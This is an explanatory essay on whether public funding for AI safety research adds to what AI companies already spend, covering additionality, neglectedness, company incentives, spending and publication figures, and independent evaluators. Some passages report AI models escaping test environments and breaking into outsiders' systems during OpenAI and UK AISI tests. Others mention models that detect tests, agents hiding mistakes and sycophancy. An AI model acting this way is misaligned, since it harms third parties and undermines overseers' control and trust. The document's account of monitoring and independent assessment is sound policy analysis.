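# Does public funding for AI safety add to what companies already spend on reliability?

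## What does it mean for public safety money to be additional?

Governments and the companies that build and sell AI systems both pay for research into making AI safe. They often fund work on similar problems, because companies have their own reasons to want products that work and do no visible harm. Evaluators of research policy use the term "additionality" to mean the part of a result that would not have happened without the funding in question.

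Suppose a government gives a university £1 million to make language models, the systems behind chatbots, more robust against unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Several AI companies are working on the same problem. If they or anyone else would have done £600,000 worth of the university's work anyway, then £400,000 of the grant, or 40%, pays for additional research. The other 60% is the replacement share, the fraction of publicly funded work that someone else would have done anyway within a stated period.

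*The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute's page for an international fund launched in 2025, lists awards of £50,000 to £1 million and a first round of over £27 million for more than 60 projects. The fund's backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, one company backer writes that its support "complements our internal alignment work". If that is right, only a small share of the fund's money replaces company spending. But a backer's description of its own motives can't establish this, because the share depends on what each research team and each company would have done without the fund.

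The counterfactual is what would have happened had the government not made the grant. In *Evaluating the additionality of innovation policy*, Antonioli and Marzucchi (2023) define an evaluation of additionality as one that looks for net effects that would not have occurred without the public intervention. Nobody observes the counterfactual directly. In *Impact of Direct Support to R&D and Innovation in Firms*, a review of grants and loans for company research, Cunningham, Gök and Laredo list the lack of comparison cases, or of benchmarks set before the funding began, among the field's persistent difficulties.

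The same review, by Cunningham and his co-authors, shows that the counterfactual is seldom all or nothing. Most of the evaluations it covers point to projects that, without support, would not have gone ahead or would have gone ahead more slowly, in less depth or with less technical sophistication. The evidence was more convincing for young and small firms. Because funding can speed up work that would have happened anyway, a replacement share means very little unless it states the period it covers. Suppose the university finishes its work in one year and a company would have taken four. The replacement share is zero over two years and 100% over five, and the government has bought three years of earlier use.

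A grant can change more than the amount of work done. The university publishes its method, whereas the company might have kept its own version secret. The counterfactual value of a grant (the value of what happened with it, minus the value of what would have happened without it) includes such differences.

### More money, more results, different conduct

The OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* distinguishes three effects that an evaluation of public research funding should look for. Input additionality is extra spending on research. Output additionality is extra results, such as a working defence against hostile inputs that nobody would otherwise have built. Behavioural additionality is a change in how research is done or what it studies, such as when a university group that has always studied image recognition switches to language models and keeps studying them after the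 grant ends.

Economists developed these measures mainly for subsidies to firms, where the test for input additionality is simply whether the firm's research spending rose by more than it would have without the subsidy. For a grant to a university, the test has to cover total spending on the problem by the university, the companies and any other funders.

Public money can produce one form of additionality without another. If only a few dozen people can do a certain kind of research and all of them already have jobs in it, extra money may increase input by raising their salaries but produce hardly any extra research. *R&D and innovation policy in the Western Balkans* estimated the effect of public support on small and medium-sized firms in six countries by matching, which compares supported firms with similar unsupported ones. It found behavioural additionality but no input or output additionality.

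Such a result is hard to interpret. The firms may have acquired habits that prove useful later, or the changes may never amount to much. Behavioural additionality is also less settled as a concept than the other two kinds. Antonioli and Marzucchi consider it a useful complement to them but say it still lacks a clear definition. *Evaluation of Behavioural Additionality of Innovation Policy*, a study of how evaluators use the idea in practice, finds that it lacks a proper unit of analysis. Two evaluators could disagree about whose behaviour the same grant should have changed. This is a problem for safety research, where drawing capable people into a new subject is often a large part of what a funder hopes to achieve.

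### Crowding out, crowding in and spillovers

Crowding out occurs when private spending falls because public money pays for the same work. Crowding in occurs when private spending rises because public money makes further work more worthwhile. The result in the £1 million example depends on how companies respond to the grant.

Suppose a company had set aside £600,000 for the same defences but cancels its project when it hears of the university's. Spending on robustness then rises by only £400,000. If the company moves its £600,000 to another safety problem, total safety spending still rises by the full £1 million. If it moves the money to advertising, total safety spending rises by only £400,000. The same grant can therefore be 40% additional for robustness and fully additional for safety, so an evaluator has to state which one they are measuring.

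A company that carries on regardless produces another pattern. Its spending does not fall, so there is no crowding out, and total spending on robustness rises by £1 million. Yet £600,000 worth of the university's work duplicates the company's. Input additionality is complete while output additionality is about 40%, assuming that the second copy of a result is worth nothing. (It may be worth something, because an independent repetition can expose mistakes.)

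Crowding in, where a grant leads a company to spend more of its own money, would raise the total. If the university publishes test inputs that expose weaknesses in a company's model, and the company spends an extra £300,000 repairing them, that £300,000 also counts as an effect of the grant.

The usual economic case for publicly funding research is that it has spillovers, meaning benefits to people who did not pay for it. A company weighs only the benefits it can capture, so it tends to invest less than would be best for society. Some research results are close to what economists call public goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which are hard to stop others from using. A published method for detecting hostile inputs is an example, because every competitor can adopt it without paying. A filter that a company tunes to its own product and keeps private is not a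 public good, even though the company's customers benefit from it.

*Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, a short analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that public and private money for AI research are complements, because public money pays for early ideas that companies then build on. It cites the American science and health agencies that funded AI experiments from the 1950s to the 1970s. This history is good evidence that public money can open up a field before companies enter it, but it has much less bearing on a grant for work that several companies are doing this year. More generally, spillovers are a reason to expect that companies leave valuable work undone, but they don't show whether a particular grant pays for that work.

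### Neglectedness

Funders who want to know where money would do most good often begin with how little a problem receives. The idea has its best-known form in the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Holden Karnofsky first developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the grant-making project that later became Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted. It breaks the good done by an extra pound into three factors:

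- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra pound spent

When importance, tractability and neglectedness are multiplied together, the middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra pound. Neglectedness in this sense depends only on the size of the existing effort. An extra £1 million is a 10% increase for a field that has £10 million and a 0.1% increase for a field that has £1 billion. If the two fields were equally important and equally tractable, the money would do a hundred times as much good in the smaller one. This assumes that equal percentage increases in funding produce equal progress, which need not be true.

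The formula also uses current resources. *Evaluation frameworks*, an essay on the same site, likewise defines neglectedness by how much work people are already doing on a problem. This present neglect can differ greatly from expected future neglect, which is how few resources the problem will have received by the time a solution is needed. For example, a field might have £10 million today, but a new law will require companies to spend £500 million on it within three years. The field is neglected now but won't be for long. A grant made today may give it a useful head start, but a funder who looked only at the £10 million would overrate the grant.

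Even a correct forecast of neglect does not settle whether a grant is additional, because neglectedness describes a field and additionality describes a particular sum of money. A government may find a tiny research field and give £1 million to its leading laboratory, only to learn that a charity had been ready to fund the same proposal. The field was neglected, the grant changed who paid, and none of the laboratory's work was additional. (The charity's money is now free for something else, and if it goes to another project in the field, the grant has added to the field after all.)

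Conversely, public money can be additional even in a crowded field if particular people or tasks lack funding. AI research is well funded overall, but academics often cannot afford the computing power they need. The National AI Research Resource, an American programme in which government and companies jointly provide computing, data and training, supported over 600 research and education projects in a two-year pilot. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, write that these projects might not have been completed otherwise, including a University of Louisiana at Lafayette study of security problems in AI coding assistants. They offer no comparison with applicants whom the programme turned away, so it is uncertain how many projects depended on its support, but it is plausible that some did.

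### Kinds of safety work

AI safety includes several kinds of work, and companies have stronger reasons to pay for some than for others. An AI office assistant that handles invoices can illustrate most of the differences.

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its user intends in ordinary use; a reliable assistant adds up a normal invoice correctly every time. Robustness is how well it keeps working on unfamiliar inputs or under deliberate attack, such as an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a different account. Content safety means preventing harmful, illegal or embarrassing output, such as directions for making a weapon. Alignment concerns what a system attempts to do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes one of its aims as designing systems that do not attempt dangerous actions in the first place. An aligned assistant would not conceal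 a mistaken payment to look successful. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. For example, Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a method from Anthropic for translating a model's internal numerical operations into ordinary language. Evaluation measures what a system can do and how it behaves, for example by testing before release whether a model can break into a simulated computer network.

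The boundaries between these kinds of work are loose. A safety-labelled grant is research money that a government awards under a heading such as safe, trustworthy, reliable or responsible AI. Such a grant may fund any of these kinds of work, and it is hard to tell which from the heading alone.

### The scale of public and private money

For AI as a whole, private money far exceeds public money. CSIS puts American federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, and American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The gap has since widened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives private investment of $285.9 billion for 2025, up 160% in a year. Stanford HAI also puts all federal AI grants and contracts from 2013 to 2024 at about $20.4 billion, a fourteenth of private investment in 2025 alone. The *Networking and Information Technology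 Research and Development Supplement* (2026), from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, contains a request of about $2.8 billion for fiscal 2026, or some $2.2 billion without the Department of War and its research agency DARPA. Congress may provide a different amount. The equivalent estimate for 2025 is about $3.3 billion, in line with the CSIS figure. The "non-defence" label may not be exact, because NITRD also applied it to an earlier 2025 request of $3,316 million, about a fifth of which was for defence bodies in NITRD's own breakdown by agency. Neither the public nor the private figure measures safety spending. The private figure counts venture capital and similar financing, which pays for data centres, salaries and sales as well as research, and it leaves out what established companies spend from their own revenue. The public figure covers AI research of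 every sort, and its largest part, nearly $1.3 billion in 2025, is for the National Institutes of Health.

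## Which safety work do companies already pay for, and how much?

Companies pay for safety work when unsafe products would lose them customers, bring lawsuits or damage their reputation. Commercial safety work is work a company would fund for those reasons alone. The more of it there is, the larger the share of a public grant for similar work that is likely to replace company spending.

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is a useful guide to these motives. It draws on desk research and dozens of confidential interviews with AI companies, their business customers, investors and officials, so its claims about what buyers want are informed judgements rather than measurements.

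### Motives by area

Much of what customers pay for in an AI product is its ability to follow instructions. The office assistant that handles invoices is worth buying only if it enters the right amounts, and its maker earns more as it improves. Much of the work on this is training with human ratings, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a study of papers from AI companies and universities, credits applied alignment research of this sort with helping to make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent.

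False statements harm the seller less directly. When a lawyer files court papers citing a case that a chatbot invented, the lawyer suffers first, although Strauss and colleagues count such errors among the liability risks of AI products. Trying to increase sales also doesn't always make answers more accurate, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Training a model on their ratings can make it sycophantic, meaning it flatters users at the expense of accuracy. A company that wants satisfied users will pay to remove the errors they notice, but has less reason to remove the others.

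Resistance to malicious inputs is worth most to businesses that connect a model to their own data and payments. If a hidden instruction in an invoice makes the model pay a thief, the customer loses the money and the supplier may lose the contract. CNAS expects established firms to be cautious for reasons like this, especially in critical infrastructure, where a failure could bring legal liability as well as bad publicity. Suppliers respond by attacking their own products before criminals do. Microsoft researchers have published lessons from such tests on 100 generative AI products.

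Companies that build products on someone else's model also pay for some of this work. They may not get the safeguards that the model maker puts in its own app, and then have to add their own. Specialist firms sell tools for this. A count that covered only the large AI developers would therefore miss part of what the private sector spends on robustness. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely or how well companies add these safeguards.

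The law is a bigger reason for companies to filter content. In October 2026, eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. CNAS describes other cases that followed suicides and murders by people who had talked intensively with chatbots. American law protects websites from liability for what their users post, but recent legal scholarship suggests that this protection probably does not cover text that a model writes.

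Retailers and advertisers also press companies to do safety work. Amazon requires advance approval for AI toys and has removed most unapproved chatbot toys aimed at children, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news feed. Few advertisers want their products to appear beside abusive material, so a company that depends on advertising has a reason to filter out such material even where no law requires it.

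Companies also loosen filters when they think customers want them to. Strauss and colleagues note that Meta loosened its rules on explicit role-play with its chatbots and that OpenAI dropped limits on generating images of real people. OpenAI also reportedly planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, then put it on hold indefinitely in March 2026. Commercial content safety can therefore fall as well as rise, so it is an unreliable basis for predicting what companies will fund in five years.

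Privacy matters to business buyers because they hold other people's data. CNAS expects some large firms to give up the most advanced models in order to keep sensitive data in-house, so suppliers would lose those sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's share prospectus, mentions data-retention issues with one of the company's models when explaining why growth slowed for a quarter. Strauss and colleagues attribute Google DeepMind's many publications on privacy and security to its interest in selling AI through secure cloud services. Individual consumers worry about thieves getting their personal information but seldom study what companies do with it, so they give companies much more reason to prevent leaks than to collect less data.

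The newest area is the monitoring of agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. An agent may delete a database before anyone reads what it did, so customers' IT and security departments want records of its actions, and software firms sell tools that collect them. AI companies also monitor their own agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well the company can oversee and interrupt agents on its systems. The same log can help an engineer find a bug and reveal an agent hiding a mistake, so ordinary quality control produces some of the evidence that safety researchers need, although researchers outside the companies seldom get to see it.

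### How the motive depends on the customer

CNAS divides the market for AI into four kinds of use and expects a different demand for safety in each.

| Who uses the AI | Reasons to pay for safety | What weakens them |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Legal duties, reputation, cautious IT departments | Buyers struggle to compare the risks of different models |
| Governments | Mistakes in military or police use can kill; officials bear more of the cost of a catastrophe | Officials may press suppliers to relax safeguards |
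| Consumers | Concern about their own data; lawsuits | Revenue depends on keeping users engaged; users don't bear the wider risks |
| The AI company itself | Fewer people have access, which limits misuse | No outside customer or public scrutiny |

A company's mix of customers therefore affects how much safety work it will fund for profit. According to investor documents that CNAS cites, Anthropic earns a substantial majority of its revenue from businesses, while OpenAI depends more on consumers but expects businesses to provide about 40% of its revenue by 2030. If businesses become the main customers, AI companies may compete to show that their models are reliable and that engineers understand how they work. Companies would then pay for more of the reliability and interpretability work that governments now fund.

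That market is still uncertain. In the US Census Bureau surveys that CNAS cites, only 18% of businesses used AI for any function. Some large insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies because they can't quantify the risk. A firm without that cover might insist on a safer product, but it might equally decide not to buy AI at all, in which case it wouldn't fund any safety work.

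An accident can suddenly change companies' motive to spend on safety. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* that each new revelation about the incident undermines trust in deployed AI. If customers share that distrust, they will ask for better evidence that models are under control before they buy, which gives an advantage to companies that can supply it. The incident also made new regulation more likely, which would give companies a legal reason to spend.

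The models escaped during OpenAI's own testing. Two months earlier, CNAS had warned about internal use because companies may see less need for safeguards on a model they won't release. The incident showed that such a model can still harm outsiders. OpenAI and its competitors probably now spend more on containing models during tests, since a second escape would be expensive.

It is less clear whether the incident raised spending on safety more broadly. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) report in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* that by September model makers were pursuing large revenues from cybersecurity. But a company can sell tools that protect customers from hackers without finding out why its own models broke into someone else's computers. Also in September, industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the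 race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. ARI, which wants Congress to pay for research on making AI dependable, also doubts that companies have enough incentive to fund it alone. ARI has an interest in that conclusion because it is campaigning for a bill on the subject.

### What the spending figures show

One of the few recent figures comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company published the estimate as part of a proposal to make AI development more visible to the public. It made the July estimate itself but plans to let independent evaluators monitor such numbers from inside the company.

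At 6%, every $1 billion of research computing includes $60 million for safety, which is more than the Alignment Project's first round of about £27 million. A single company could therefore outspend that round on computing alone. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it could afford to do this, but the revenue figure isn't evidence that it spent the money this way.

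One week may not be typical of a year. Computing is also a poor measure of effort, because a team that studies the inside of a model may need many people but far fewer chips than it takes to train a new model. If safety researchers generally use less computing than their colleagues, 6% of the computing could correspond to a much larger share of the staff.

Company pledges are even less reliable. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to research on controlling the most dangerous kind of AI. Sources told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the company never delivered it. The *New Yorker* later found that the team responsible received 1–2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI had dissolved the team by May 2024. An evaluator who took the pledge at face value would have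 overestimated how much of this work OpenAI would do, and so underestimated what a public grant could add.

OpenAI's 1–2% and Anthropic's 6% measure different things, so we cannot conclude from them that Anthropic devotes several times as much of its computing to safety. OpenAI's figure covers one team and excludes safety work elsewhere in the company. Anthropic's figure covers safety work in general, but only as a share of research computing.

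Even if companies disclosed more, it would still be unclear what counts as safety spending. Suppose a company spends $100 million training its assistant to admit when it doesn't know something. The work prevents harmful errors and also makes the assistant easier to sell, so an accountant could reasonably count all, some or none of the $100 million as safety. Filters are also hard to classify, because checking every message for dangerous requests is a large running cost that is plainly for safety but isn't research.

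*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system for disclosing how AI companies use their computing. Companies would log each job with details such as the model, the type of chip and the hours used, then report how much computing went into making models more capable. Dean and Larsen devote a separate supplement to where capabilities research ends and other research begins. Even if everyone accepted their boundary, subtracting capabilities research from the total would not give a figure for safety, because the remainder would include serving customers, which takes 51% of all computing in one of their examples.

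Someone evaluating whether public funding adds anything can avoid some of this by asking whether the company would have done the work anyway. The $100 million of training replaces publicly funded work on the same problem even if the company books it all as product development.

The company's reasons for funding safety work don't affect that calculation either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Such a company may fund safety work that earns it nothing. The counterfactual should include that work too, though it may be harder to predict than work that pays for itself. Mowshowitz thinks the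 prospectus understates Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety.

### What companies publish

Published papers are easier to count than spending. Strauss and colleagues compared papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They searched OpenAlex, an open research database, for work on language models and other generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, for a total of 9,439 papers.

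They then kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "risk", "bias" or "robustness", and used an OpenAI model to select those about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. The model also put each paper into one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, risks after deployment, ethics and bias, the safety of agents, interpretability, policy, and privacy and security.

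Strauss and colleagues divided each paper among institutions in proportion to its authors, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got credit for half a paper. By this measure, safety and reliability made up about a sixth of the companies' output (255 of 1,527 papers) and about an eighth of the universities' (438 of 3,578). Company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers.

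The companies concentrated their safety research heavily on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and both grew quickly. Most of the research examined models before release. The companies gave less attention to problems that appear once people use a product, such as bias against particular groups, which they had largely left to universities. Research on the safety of agents was scarce, but the data end in March 2025, and companies have released far more capable agents since.

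A separate keyword search for papers on risky uses and on problems that matter after release matched only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table gives the counts, adjusted for authorship, and the last column gives the ratios calculated from them.

| Subject of paper | Universities | Companies | University papers per company paper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
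| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |

Companies published almost as much as universities on accuracy, the subject with the clearest link to sales. They published less than a sixth as much as universities on misinformation, where most of the harm falls on people other than the customer. We would expect this pattern if profit guided the companies' choice of subject. However, the numbers are small and the search was crude. It included any paper with a word like "financial" in its title or abstract, and only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were about safety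 or reliability.

In the journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (*IEEE Access*, 2026), Strauss and colleagues attribute the shift away from deployed systems to concern about existential risk as well as commercial pressure. Some researchers work on alignment because they fear that future AI could escape human control, and companies have hired many of them. If that explanation is right, some corporate alignment research would shrink if those people left, even if sales stayed the same. Universities don't sell chatbots, so their own 6% also needs explaining. One likely reason is that outside researchers can rarely get companies' records of how people use their products.

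Gaps in the data affect the comparison. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website, so they probably undercount its work. They also appear to have missed the full version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had 13,000 citations and described the kind of safety work that companies have most reason to fund. Their preprint is inconsistent about which OpenAI model sorted the papers, which makes the sorting harder to repeat.

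More fundamentally, companies do not publish all their work. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report that it was holding back research for competitive reasons, and note that it had also taken on the development of Google's Gemini models. Secrecy can't explain the whole decline in the data, because Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington also published less. But it does mean that a company could publish fewer papers while doing more safety work.

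The number of papers on a topic can be a poor guide to how much work companies do on it. Companies routinely run content filters on their products, yet Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their entire collection, two of them about screening advertisements on Google. A government that relied on this count would conclude that hardly anyone works on filtering, and might then pay a university to build something that several companies already have.

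## Which safety work do companies leave undone, and why?

A profitable company stops paying for safety research once spending another pound would bring it less than a pound in return. Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that firms fund too little basic research because nobody can predict what it will produce, and much of its value goes to others. He expected firms that make many different products to fund more of it, because they are more likely to have a use for a surprising result.

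Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), argued that markets underinvest in research because it is risky, because inventors capture only part of the benefit, and because knowledge that was expensive to produce costs almost nothing to reuse. Inventors must charge for that knowledge to earn anything from it, but charging keeps out people who could have used it at no extra cost. Like Nelson, Arrow expected the shortfall to be greatest in basic research.

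Safety research has further problems, because its benefit is often an accident that doesn't happen to somebody else.

### Harm to outsiders

Suppose a fault in an AI agent will cause £10 million of damage. The developer and its customers will bear £2 million, and strangers whose computers the agent breaks into will bear £8 million, which economists call an externality. Research costing £3 million would prevent all the damage. Society would gain £7 million from the research, but the developer and its customers would together lose £1 million, so the developer has no financial reason to do the research unless courts, regulators or bad publicity make it bear more of the damage.

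Something similar happened in 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. The owners of those systems had no say in how carefully anyone prepared the tests.

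Even so, companies sometimes pay for work that protects outsiders. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no others of similar severity. By then Anthropic had disclosed three of the cases, so its reputation was at stake.

Publicity has less effect when nobody can trace the harm to a company. If thousands of agents from different developers gradually make fraud cheaper, each developer can reasonably blame the others. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch, a Berkeley researcher, considers such externalities, from many AI systems and many competing owners, the most likely source of existential risk.

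### Results that rivals can copy

If a developer spends £20 million on a method for detecting deception in models and then publishes it, rivals can use it for free. Selling the method is also awkward because, as Arrow pointed out, buyers can't judge what knowledge is worth until they know it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

Companies' fear of being copied already limits what outsiders can learn about AI risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This evidence bears on the serious risk that AI will speed up its own development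 faster than people can control it, but it also reveals how Anthropic builds its models. A company may therefore have to keep a result secret even if it would like its rivals to be safer.

A company often wants other companies' AI to be safer too, because an accident at one can bring distrust and new laws on all of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes research on managing AI's risks as often an area of mutual interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. But a shared interest doesn't settle who pays. If a safety method costs £20 million and is worth £6 million to each of five companies, it is worth £30 million to them together, but none would fund it alone, and each would do best if the other four paid.

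### Distant payoffs

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams looked for evidence that firms neglect slow research. They studied cancer drugs because the time needed to test one depends on how long patients live. To show that a drug prolongs life, researchers have to wait until enough patients in the comparison group have died. One trial in advanced prostate cancer followed patients for about 13 months and took three years in all. Another, in prostate cancer that had not spread, followed patients for about nine years and took 18 years in all. Companies usually apply for a patent before trials begin, so a long trial uses up much of the patent's 20 years.

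Budish and his co-authors combined a register of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for each type and stage of cancer. They found roughly 9% fewer trials where the five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher. This pattern alone doesn't prove that delay discourages companies, because treatments for advanced cancer might be easier to find or in greater demand.

They therefore made two further comparisons. In blood cancers, regulators often accept an early sign such as blood counts in place of survival, so trials can be short even when patients live for years. For these cancers, the link between longer survival and less research largely disappeared. The link was also weaker among publicly funded trials than private ones. These comparisons are good evidence that companies avoid slow projects and that public funders avoid them less.

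Budish, Roin and Williams estimate that missing research deprived Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 of about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. This estimate is much less certain than the pattern in the trials, because it depends on how much the research would have improved survival.

There are two proposed explanations for why companies neglect slow research. Long projects use up patent time before a product can be sold, and firms are less willing than society to wait for benefits. AI companies rely more on secrecy and speed than on patents, so mainly the second applies to them. This impatience probably matters most for theory about systems that don't exist yet, such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals and make decisions. A company that funds agent foundations this year has less to spend on its next model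 and might wait a decade for a usable result. If very powerful AI arrives within a few years, the benefits of finished research come sooner, but slow research may not finish in time.

The blood-cancer result suggests a trustworthy early measure of success as a remedy. For AI, this could be a test that predicts how a model will behave when the stakes are high. Such tests are hard to build because some models can detect them. Casper and Mindermann count better tests for such models among their most urgent priorities.

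### Losses too large to pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. Imagine one worth $50 billion whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is at most $50 million, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $50 billion. Research that halved the chance would be worth $2.5 billion a year to society and $25 million to the company's owners.

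Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Once the damages a court can award exceed what the company has, raising them further makes no difference. Compulsory insurance could help, but only if more insurers were willing to cover AI. The calculation leaves out other motives, such as executives' fear that they or their families would die in the pandemic.

Work on ordinary product quality stops short of the reliability needed to prevent rare catastrophes. In a 2020 overview of AI research areas, Critch calculates that if an AI system performs a certain kind of operation a million times, each one must be about 99.99994% safe for us to be even 55% sure that none causes a catastrophe. A business would gladly buy an office assistant that got one invoice in 10,000 wrong, so customers would stop paying for improvements long before it reached that standard.

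### Checks that a company can't do on itself

A company benefits if people believe its models are safe, whether or not they are. Customers who can't tell a careful developer from a careless one won't pay more for the careful one's product, so developers have less reason to be careful. An auditor paid by the company only partly solves this, because the auditor wants to be hired again. The company can therefore pay for excellent internal tests, but it can't simply buy independent confirmation of them.

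METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows what an outsider can add. The company had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also judged its monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested.

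The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about the published review, but because Anthropic held a veto, readers can't know whether a harsher review would have been published.

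Anthropic has since given up that veto for METR's embedded staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't block the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require some redactions.

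METR has already published a conclusion that was partly unfavorable to the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust because the heavy redactions described above cover the evidence from the same assessment, though METR is allowed to disclose when a redaction matters to its findings.

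OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for non-public information to be redacted.

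Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and customers put the least pressure on OpenAI over those models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive the full findings.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them.

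Neither METR nor Transluce takes a fee from the companies. OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing and provide devices and desks. METR gets extensive free access to companies' models but accepts no money from them and no donations from employees of leading AI companies. METR's donors include the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, so public money already funds some of the independence that a company can't supply.

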